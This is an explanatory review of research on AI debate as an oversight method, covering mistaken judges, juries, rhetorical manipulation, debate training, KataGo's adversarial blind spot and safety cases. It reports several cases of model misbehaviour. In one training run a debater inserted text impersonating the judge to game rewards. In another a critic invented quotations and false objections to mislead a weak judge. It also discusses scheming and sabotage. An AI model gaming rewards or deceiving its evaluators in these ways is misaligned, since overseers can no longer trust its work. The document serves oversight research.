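Correlated errors are also a problem for layered oversight, where someone has to combine many separate findings into one conclusion. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. In its example, ten papers suggest that a new system isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal), but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave.

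Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a safe system always passes each of ten tests, while a scheming one passes each with probability 0.5. If the tests are independent, a scheming system passes all ten with probability 1/1,024, so ten passes divide the odds of scheming by 1,024. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system passes every test. The probability that it passes all ten is then

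0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

and ten passes divide the odds by only about 10. Every test may have been done correctly and reported honestly. The mistake would be to treat the ten results as independent.

Existing methods of oversight have no good way to prevent this mistake. Debate breaks a claim into parts that support it by deduction, and like the other methods, it relies on the parts being easy to recombine. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the right conclusion depends on how the parts are related. Some relations are easy to see, such as two studies using the same technique, but others may be unknown. Findings can even be dependent as a group when no two are correlated, which the juror formula would not detect because it uses only correlations between pairs.

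*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* suggests mapping such dependencies with networks of conditional probabilities, as engineers have proposed. It also suggests having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture its findings, so that people have fewer results to check and combine. Researchers would still have to test whether either approach catches an assumption that the agents and their reviewers all share.

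## Experiments in which a separate judge hears the refutation

When a separate judge hears the debate, the debaters no longer have to accept the right answer themselves, but the judge may also hold a false belief.

### Judges who don't know and judges who are mistaken

Most early experiments used judges who simply lacked the answer. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read, as Michael and colleagues had done with human debaters. Debate helped both human and model judges. Kenton and colleagues then tried problems in mathematics, coding and logic that the judge could see in full. According to the summary by Carro and colleagues, debate on these problems didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

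*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also reports that debate's advantage in the story experiments weakens when the judge can read the story. Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters quoting useful passages rather than exposing mistakes.

Unlike a judge who hasn't read the story, a mistaken judge has to give up a belief to reach the right answer. To study mistaken judges, researchers have to ask judges what they believe before the debate starts.

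### People who begin with the wrong answer

Carro and colleagues did this with ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. Each participant first chose between two general claims, for example that humans have or have not achieved controlled nuclear fusion on Earth. They then chose between two specific claims that fitted those views. For the fusion topic, one was that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, had produced a record 59 megajoules of fusion energy, and the other was that it had failed to generate any plasma. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the specific claims over three rounds, in at most 100 words a turn, and the participant chose again.

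The researchers ran five such experiments with 507 people in all. In the simplest, 92 people each judged a debate alone, and the share who chose the right specific claim rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a consultant instead. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

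Converting the percentages to counts shows where the difference came from.

| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the wrong answers as debate did. But debate left most right answers unchanged, while consultancy overturned right answers as often as it corrected wrong ones. This happened because half the consultants were arguing for the false claim and nobody contradicted them.

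Among the 45 people who began with the false general belief, accuracy on the specific claim rose from 20.0% before the debate to 44.4% after it, so more than half still had the wrong answer. Thirteen people switched to the right answer and two switched away from it. This difference was significant on its own (p is about 0.007), but not after Carro and colleagues corrected for the many tests they ran (p = 0.163).

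The false general belief doesn't seem to have made people harder to correct. Debate corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers (36%) among people whose general belief was false, and 6 of 18 (33%) among people whose general belief was true. This may be because the beliefs were weak to begin with. Carro and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, and people with false general beliefs rated their confidence in their specific answers at only 61 out of 100 on average. Many of them were probably guessing, so the experiment is better evidence about mild misconceptions than about robust errors.

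If the debate had corrected the general belief, people should also have done better on other questions about the same topic. Carro and colleagues tested this with 89 people, who judged a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the first claim before the debate. But the likely range for the 58.4% figure was 49% to 67%, which includes the rate expected from guessing, so it is unclear whether the correction carried over to other questions.

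### Sceptics, and what 15.2% measures

In an earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) examined stronger beliefs, this time about COVID-19. They screened 650 people and picked 34 with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics to act as judges. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite source documents, and the judges could ask questions.

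The study's full figures differ from those in its abstract, which reports an improvement of 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. The abstract's figures suggest that debate helped people who already held the accepted view about three times as much.

| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Debate's lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
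| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 figures are the gaps between final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. Debate raised accuracy from its starting level by 6.9 points for mainstream judges and 7.0 for sceptics. Almost all the difference between the groups comes from consultancy, which lowered accuracy by 7.5 points for mainstream judges and raised it by 5.0 for sceptics.

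Rahman and colleagues also give two conflicting p-values for the 4.7-point difference. The main text gives p = 0.2, which means the difference could be due to chance, but the caption to their accuracy chart gives p < 0.01. The main text must be right, because with about 220 sessions on each side, the standard error is roughly 4.5 points, about the size of the difference itself.

Sceptics were nearly as accurate as mainstream judges before the debates began, so a sceptical outlook was a poor guide to who was wrong about a particular claim. The judges' initial confidence is more informative. Among judges who started with the wrong answer, debate corrected

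- 61.5% of those with confidence below 40 out of 100
- 50.0% of those between 40 and 70
- 33.3% of those above 70.

This is the closest these experiments with people come to measuring robust errors. It suggests that debate still corrects a good share of confident mistakes, but only about half as many as tentative ones. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of the most confident mistakes, though the difference from debate was not significant.

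The consultancies in which the consultant was right and the judge wrong give a more direct measure of how persuasive a sound refutation is. In these, mainstream judges switched to the right answer 77.5% of the time. In debates, where they heard the truth from one side and a defence of their mistake from the other, they switched about 43% of the time, so an opponent's reply nearly halved the rate of correction. But mainstream judges abandoned only about 13% of their right answers in debates, compared with 60.5% when a mistaken consultant disagreed with them. A judge who doesn't know which side is right can't get consultancy's higher rate of correction without also being misled more often.

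### Models told what to believe

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use models instead. Carro and colleagues had five commercial models judge the same debates. The models already answered most of the questions correctly without prompting, so the researchers used the system prompt to give half of the judges a false general belief and the other half a true one.

Judges with a true belief improved after debate in all five models. The results for judges with a false belief were much less consistent.

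| Judge given a false belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

The fall for Claude could be due to chance, but the fall for GPT-5.2 and the rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly aren't. The rise for Gemini is less encouraging than it looks, because in 198 judgments it changed 40 wrong answers to right ones but also changed all seven answers that were initially right.

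Claude's falling score might mean that debate strengthens a mistaken judge's belief. One side of a debate always argues for what the judge already believes, which can give the judge new reasons to believe it. Consultancies instead weakened Claude's initial beliefs, raising accuracy from 11% to 21% for judges with the false belief and lowering it from 92% to 75% for those with the true one.

But the judges that kept the false answer may just have been following instructions, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. Their system prompt included the instruction to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". When asked for a final verdict, they were told to rely only on the assigned belief and the debate, not on general knowledge, though they could change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Excluding general knowledge is a particular problem because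 a judge would normally use it to decide whether a debater has made something up. In other experiments, models that had a falsehood only in their prompt often dropped it under pressure, which also suggests that a prompted belief is a poor substitute for a robust error.

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates with judges who had no assigned belief, and those judges made some mistakes of their own, which allows a rough test. If models were generally bad at accepting refutations, debate should have corrected few of these mistakes too.

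| Judge | Wrong answers corrected, false belief in the prompt | Wrong answers corrected, no assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 of 172 (8%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 165 (4%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 186 (6%) | 6 of 14 (43%) |
| GPT-4o | 42 of 163 (26%) | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 of 191 (21%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| All five | 113 of 877 (13%) | 42 of 115 (37%) |

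Debate corrected 37% of the natural mistakes, close to the 35% it corrected in people, but only 13% of those made under a prompted belief. The prompt's effect was clearest in GPT-5.2, which corrected 26 of its 27 wrong answers after debate when its prompt contained a true belief, but only 6 of 165 when the belief was false. There were few natural mistakes, and they cover even fewer separate claims because each debate appears twice, with the arguments in both orders. Some of these mistakes were also probably guesses, which are easy to give up. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the apparent resistance to correction came from the instructions.

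The judges without an assigned belief also lost some right answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance. No other model's accuracy changed significantly. Claude's accuracy may have fallen because it was too close in ability to the debaters to learn much from them. Carro and colleagues suggest more generally that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief.

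Smaller open-weight models were much worse judges. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, without any assigned belief. Its verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. It chose the right claim 67.7% of the time when the case for that claim came first, and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. Judges like these respond mostly to position, so training on their verdicts would largely reward debaters for speaking first.

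Rahman and colleagues had better results with a different kind of prompt. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges. These simulated people reached 78.5% accuracy after debates in which the debaters knew whom they were addressing, compared with 70.1% for the real people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. But a final score doesn't show whether a judge changed its mind. GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers and used them despite its persona. The prompts in the later study told judges not to do this.

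### Juries with a mistaken majority

Carro and colleagues also tested juries by sorting 216 of their human participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority vote was right in 62.5% of groups after the debate, up from 43.1% before it. Giving more weight to confident voters, who were more often right, raised the final figure slightly, to 65.3%. Across the experiments in which people judged the specific claim they had read about, 61.3% of all verdicts after debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85.

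In half of the groups, most members held the false general belief. These groups' accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, or to 44.4% with weighted votes. As with individual judges, debate corrected many of these groups, but most still reached the wrong verdict.

Discussing a debate afterwards did not make judges more accurate. In another experiment, 127 people judged a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Among those who began with the false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48.0%, although confidence kept rising. Discussion works very well on logic puzzles, where someone who has the answer can demonstrate it. These people were discussing facts that none of them could look up, so they had little to add to what the debaters had told them.

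Model juries did worse. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each with an assigned belief, decided by majority vote, accuracy went from 50.5% to 53.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. When the judges had to discuss the case and reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Most of the loss came from juries in which a majority had been assigned the true belief. These juries began the discussion with the right answer 92.6% of the time. Juries of seven were no more accurate than juries of three.

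The discussions among copies also favoured the wrong side. In juries of seven, an outvoted judge who had been given the true belief gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time, while one given the false belief gave up a wrong answer only 8.6% of the time. Carro and colleagues then built juries from five different models and gave the judges different demographic personas. In these mixed juries, outvoted judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time, so discussion favoured the truth. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion in mixed juries of seven, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in juries of copies.

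This fits the theory that juries need members with different errors, but there are other explanations. The mixed juries differed in both models and personas, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The false beliefs also took hold less well in the mixed juries, and a judge can easily abandon a belief it never really adopted. Carro and colleagues did not test majority voting in mixed juries, which would be the simplest way to use them.

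### Persuasion that has nothing to do with the truth

A judge with no prior belief at all can still have predictable weaknesses. Liu and colleagues looked for them with four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit. The researchers kept most of the debate fixed and rewrote one side's arguments with one of four devices:

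- anchoring, which relies on the judge's attachment to the first information they heard
- logical fallacies, such as presenting only two options when there are more
- professional-sounding jargon
- longer speeches.

On average, the devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2 points. A side that would otherwise win half its debates would win about 59% with them. Liu and colleagues altered the true side and the false side equally often, so the shift measures persuasion independent of which side is right.

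None of the four devices had a statistically significant effect on its own. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for longer speeches, and far fewer people saw each device than saw at least one of the four. The estimate for longer speeches is also hard to interpret, because the researchers lengthened them partly by adding another supporting reason, and being moved by an extra reason isn't necessarily a bias.

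Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for effective rhetoric. They first showed each one to six model judges and kept it only if the rhetorical device swayed at least one judge towards the side using it and none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points are therefore the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on a model, and a typical attempt might do less. However, training debaters to win would select arguments in much the same way, by keeping what works on the judge, so the experiment may be a fair guide to what such training could produce. One difference is that Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, whereas in training both sides would learn the devices, and the effects might partly cancel out.

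They report an even larger effect of speaking order. People were right 63% of the time when the accuser of the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that side spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so this compares two of the stories with the other two. The same gap would appear if the stories where that side spoke first were easier to solve.

Judges who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 people who correctly identified the altered side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People whose written explanations focused on physical evidence, such as objects at the scene, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who explained their choice. This may be because more careful readers both look for physical evidence and solve more mysteries, but the result also fits the finding that people follow arguments to the truth most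 reliably when the arguments contain something they can check.

### When the critic has to be better than the judge

The experiments of Elasky and colleagues come closest to how a developer might use debate to score a model's work. A model, the proposer, answers a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. A critic then checks the answer and says whether it agrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is correct. Unlike the debaters in the other experiments, the critic is free to endorse the answer. In the comparison without a critic, the proposer defends its answer.

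The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. The researchers tested five pairs of models. They also had Claude Opus review a selection of the verdicts and estimate how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Stronger model and judge | Gain in score from the critic | Judges who checked, without and with the critic | Wrong answers that the critic endorsed |
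|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% | 22% |
| Qwen3.5 122B, Qwen3.5 35B | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% | 27% |
| gpt-oss 120B, gpt-oss 20B | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, Qwen3 4B | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% | 37% |

Debate helped in the first three pairs, where the critic was clearly better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. It had no detectable effect in the other two, where the critic was about equal to the judge alone. All five critics were better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage isn't enough for debate to help, and the critic also has to know something the judge doesn't.

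The judge also has to check the criticism. One programming problem asked for a tree with n points whose branches had a given total size, s. The proposer's code rejected a request as impossible only if s was less than n. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which is 5 for three points, so a total of 3 is impossible. The judge had approved the code when it saw no criticism. After reading the criticism, it worked through the three-point case itself and rejected the code.

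In another problem, a gpt-oss critic correctly objected that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table of checks, one of which described a special rule for zero that wasn't in the code, and approved the answer with 99% confidence. The judge could have tested the objection in a few steps, but treated it as an opinion it was free to accept or reject.

These two conditions are plausible, but the evidence for them is limited. There are only five pairs, and both conditions fail in the same two, so nobody can tell which matters more. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model, the score with a critic hardly changed, but the score without one rose so much that the critic's contribution shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. Giving the original judge a simpler prompt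 reduced the contribution to 7.3 points. Judges did as well after the critic's first message as after a full debate.

The first condition is hardest to meet for robust errors. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the work, that the critic and the proposer were two copies of the same model. A copy can often spot a random slip, but it probably shares the proposer's false beliefs and will endorse answers based on them. Critics in the five pairs endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they read. In the pairs where debate helped, the judges' final scores were within about three points of the critics' scores, which suggests that the judges had largely adopted the critics' judgments, including the mistaken ones.

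An average score can hide this. Suppose a judge alone catches 60 of 100 wrong answers, including 12 of the 20 that come from a belief the proposer and critic share. The critic catches none of those 20 but all of the other 80. If the judge simply follows the critic, its total rises from 60 to 80, but it no longer catches any of the 20 shared errors, which are the hardest to correct.

Those numbers are invented, but the Opus pair shows a similar pattern. Adding the critic's first message to the bare answer raised the judge's score by 14.0 points. Almost all of this gain came from correct answers, which the judge had been rejecting too often. Its acceptance rate rose by 33.3 points for correct answers and by 8.5 points for wrong ones. The increase for wrong answers is only about four answers out of 47, so it may be chance, but it is what one would expect from a critic that endorsed half of the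 wrong answers.

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic and the judge on a sample of problems with known answers before relying on debate, and reading some transcripts to see whether the judge checks what the critic tells it. For robust errors, the test would also need to isolate the questions on which the proposer keeps giving the same wrong answer. A developer could find these by asking the proposer each question many times, then compare the critic with the judge on those questions alone. Elasky and colleagues used a single answer to each problem, so their results mix robust errors with slips that a second attempt might have fixed.

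## Whether training on verdicts removes an error that argument leaves in place

A correct verdict changes the model that gave the wrong answer only if the developers train it on that verdict. Whether this training removes a robust error depends on the judge and on whether the model ever gives the right answer, since the judge can only reward answers the model gives.

### From a verdict to a change in the weights

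In reinforcement learning, a model typically answers the same question several times, and each answer receives a reward. A common method compares each reward with the average for that question, then adjusts the weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model gives 16 answers, 14 wrong and two right, and the judge's verdicts are worth 0.25 to each wrong answer and 0.75 to each right one. The average reward is

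(14 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.75) / 16 = 0.3125,

so each right answer scores 0.4375 above the average and each wrong one 0.0625 below it. Like Harry's coach, training moves the model towards the right answer without having to persuade it.

Early experiments used verdicts to train models to argue rather than to correct their errors. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then practised against itself, with the judge's confidence in its side as the reward. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. Training consultants in a similar way didn't produce this gain. But the researchers assigned the sides, so the model was rewarded for defending wrong answers as well as right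 ones. That may help a judge, but it does nothing to correct the debater's false beliefs.

### Debate training in mathematics

Training on verdicts can make a model unlearn a wrong answer only if the model chooses its own answers. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran an experiment that met this condition, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model acts as the judge. One model, about as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both debaters. As Alice it solved competition-style mathematics problems, and as Bob it criticised the solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the votes judged it right, Alice received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

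For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob and, separately, with an answer key in place of the judge. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on problems held back from training.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Without Bob, Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent, and about 90% of her solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer.

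The table also shows roughly how much a better judge could have helped. At its peak, debate training left 25.3% of the problems wrong, and training with the answer key left 22.7% wrong, so perfect verdicts would have removed only about a tenth of the remaining errors. Most of those errors therefore don't seem to have come from wrong verdicts, though the estimate is loose because the researchers ran the answer-key version only once and didn't separate robust errors from slips.

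Debate worked only after the researchers limited Bob's critiques to 150 words. In early trials they grew longer and longer, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. The limit prevented this, but it also kept him from fully explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something constrains them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge.

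Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by another team, which trained a Qwen model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. One likely reason a model can improve while the verdicts on its work get worse is that training depends on differences between rewards. If right answers receive 0.8 and wrong ones 0.4, and spurious objections lower these to 0.3 and 0.1, right answers still receive the higher reward. Training starts to do harm when the objections lower the reward for right answers below the reward for wrong ones.

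The evidence is mixed on how much the critic's own training contributes. In the DeepMind experiments, a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The DeepMind researchers cite another group that simulated training by picking the best of many attempts and found that optimising the critic added little.

Another experiment is closer to the case of a judge who resists a sound refutation. The researchers froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when he was rewarded for doing so, but he improved only slowly when his reward depended on getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy to learn from.

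### The sampling limit

Even with a perfect judge, training can reinforce only the answers that a model sometimes gives. The table shows how often a batch of 16 attempts includes the right answer.

| Right answers among the model's attempts | Chance that a batch includes one | Average number of batches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 6.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 63 |
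| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 625 |

If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and earn the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If the rewards differ, training favours whichever attempt has the best argument for the wrong answer, so the model can get better at arguing for the error without making it less often.

Robust errors tend to fall near the bottom of this table because a model that keeps its answer when asked again will, almost by definition, rarely give a different one. Bob faces a similar limit, since training can reward a refutation only if he sometimes produces it.

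The limit is less strict than it looks, because models apply what they learn on one question to others. A model that never checks for zero in hard algebra problems may sometimes do so in easy ones, and rewarding the check there could make it more common in hard ones too. The DeepMind gains were on problems the model had not trained on, so some of what it learned did carry over. But tricks that fool a judge seem to carry over more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because a judge has much the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem may need different mathematics.

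In another of their experiments, they instructed Alice to give wrong answers, and her accuracy started much lower than usual. Training on verdicts raised it to about the usual peak, as she learned to ignore the instruction. But she could already solve many of these problems, and at one point she let slip that she was supposed to be giving a wrong answer. A sincerely mistaken model does not already know the right answers in this way.

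### Demonstrations and supervised correction

A developer who knows the right answer can get round the sampling limit by training the model to imitate it. To see how much difference this makes, treat each answer as a single choice, and let p be the probability that the model gives the right one. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average push that reward training gives to the model's score for the right answer is proportional to p(1 − p). With imitation, the push is proportional to 1 − p. For p = 1/10,000 these come to

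- about 0.0001 with rewards
- 0.9999 with imitation.

So imitation pushes about 10,000 times as hard on the answers that the model is least likely to give.

The drawback is that someone has to supply the right answer, and debate is meant for questions where people often can't. If a debater gives the right answer and convinces the judge, the developer could use that answer as a demonstration. But if both debaters are copies with the same false belief, the answer would have to come from a different model. The developer could also put the refutation in the model's instructions, collect any right answers it then gives, and train it to give them without the refutation. This works only for errors that the model corrects at least occasionally when given the refutation, which excludes the most robust ones.

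Imitating right answers can also leave the faulty reasoning behind the old ones in place, just as adopting a challenger's answer can.

### KataGo's blind spot

Developers can also start a model's practice in situations where its error matters and let it find the right response. KataGo's developers did this after researchers found a serious flaw in the program, which plays the board game Go. The rules of Go determine the winner, so the judge is never wrong, and any error that survives training must have another cause.

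In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. The opponent won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million.

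KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often fell only one move before the capture. Yet the opponent that beat it loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the opponent's strategy by studying its games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

Self-play probably missed the flaw because both players had it. If neither player recognises that a ring is in danger, neither attacks it, and neither loses a game because of the mistake. Similarly, if copies of a debater share a false belief, neither challenges it, so training on verdicts doesn't correct it, even with a perfect judge.

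In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions based on the attack as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, a retrained network won all 50 test games against the original opponent while examining only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further, the opponent won 47% of games against the same network when the network examined 4,096 positions per move, still by capturing rings.

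In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and two programs of their own. One had gone through nine rounds of attack and retraining, and the other used a transformer, a different type of network from KataGo's.

| Program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
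| KataGo, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Retrained for nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Retrained for nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The ring attacks differ in details such as the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it. A person who understands why one ring is in danger can defend the others about as easily. The programs could not, so retraining evidently didn't teach them the general principle.

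Retraining did more than make the programs memorise particular games, though. The program that went through nine rounds could usually beat all the earlier attackers. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Retraining made the error rarer and harder to exploit without removing its cause. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem.

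They suspect self-play as the cause, since the transformer had the flaw too, but self-play can't be the whole explanation. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. The attack's chance of success was still 70% against a conventional network, and 24% against one that mixed in transformer layers. Human experts rarely build such rings, so their games may contain few useful examples. The 24% figure comes from 24 existing games and may understate the weakness to new attacks, since KataGo had also looked nearly fixed when tested on existing attacks. Versions of KataGo released since May 2024 may have improved further.

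Testing a debate-trained model on familiar questions can therefore overstate how much of an error the training has corrected. A fairer test would be to freeze the trained model and train a new opponent to find the same error in other forms. Language models might generalise better than Go programs because they can state the general principle. But the adoption problem suggests that a model that can state a principle may still not use it in its reasoning.

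### What a safety case has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours and produces something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The argument makes four main claims:

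- Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could win noticeably more with a different strategy.
- At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
- That fraction stays small in use, because debate and retraining continue.
- The company can tolerate that many errors.

The sampling limit is a problem for the claim about equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues want evidence that the debaters aren't missing out on rewards from strategies they never try. They worry mainly about a model that avoids those strategies on purpose, but a robust error has the same effect without intent. One test they suggest is to hold Alice fixed and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't missing much. Wang's team did something close to this with KataGo, which would have failed the test badly.

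The DeepMind researchers matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent, and progress seemed to level off after about 40% of training. This is weaker evidence of equilibrium, because two debaters with a shared blind spot could look equally stable.

The claim about errors at equilibrium depends on people judging small questions without too much systematic error. Using experienced judges may not ensure this, since people who had judged debates before were no more accurate than others in Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates. The sketch is also written for prover-estimator debate, and the first full trial of that protocol with reinforcement learning was discouraging. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, reports misaligned incentives even though the rewards were carefully matched to the theory.

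Retraining during use should catch new errors as the agent's work changes, but it won't catch an error that the judge accepts, because the same kind of judge decides the rewards before and after release.

A low error rate may be less reassuring when the errors share a cause. Buhl and colleagues treat each remaining error as if it did the most harm possible, then argue that serious sabotage would require several bad actions in one run. Suppose it requires five, and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. If errors are independent, about 0.4% of runs contain five or more. Suppose instead that all the errors come from one false belief, which matters in a tenth of runs and causes ten errors in each. The error rate is still 0.1%, but 10% of runs contain at least five errors.

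The belief is in the agent's weights, so resetting the datacentre wouldn't help. Honest mistakes aren't chosen to do harm, so ten of them may well do less damage than ten acts of sabotage. Buhl and colleagues say the argument isn't strong with current techniques and wouldn't cover uses where a few errors could be disastrous.

### Proof checkers as judges

Some claims can be checked by a program instead of a judge who can be persuaded. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so confident wording and long explanations don't affect the result.

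A model that goes from ab = ac to b = c in Lean, for example, has to prove that a isn't zero. If it habitually skips this step, Lean rejects its proof every time. The answer key in the DeepMind experiment was more lenient because it checked only final answers, so it would reward a right answer that came from bad reasoning.

Reliable verdicts also make the sampling limit easier to overcome. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 10,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of finding at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify and the developer can use as a demonstration. A judge that wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs would accept about 100 of them in the same batch, and the developer couldn't tell which proof to use.

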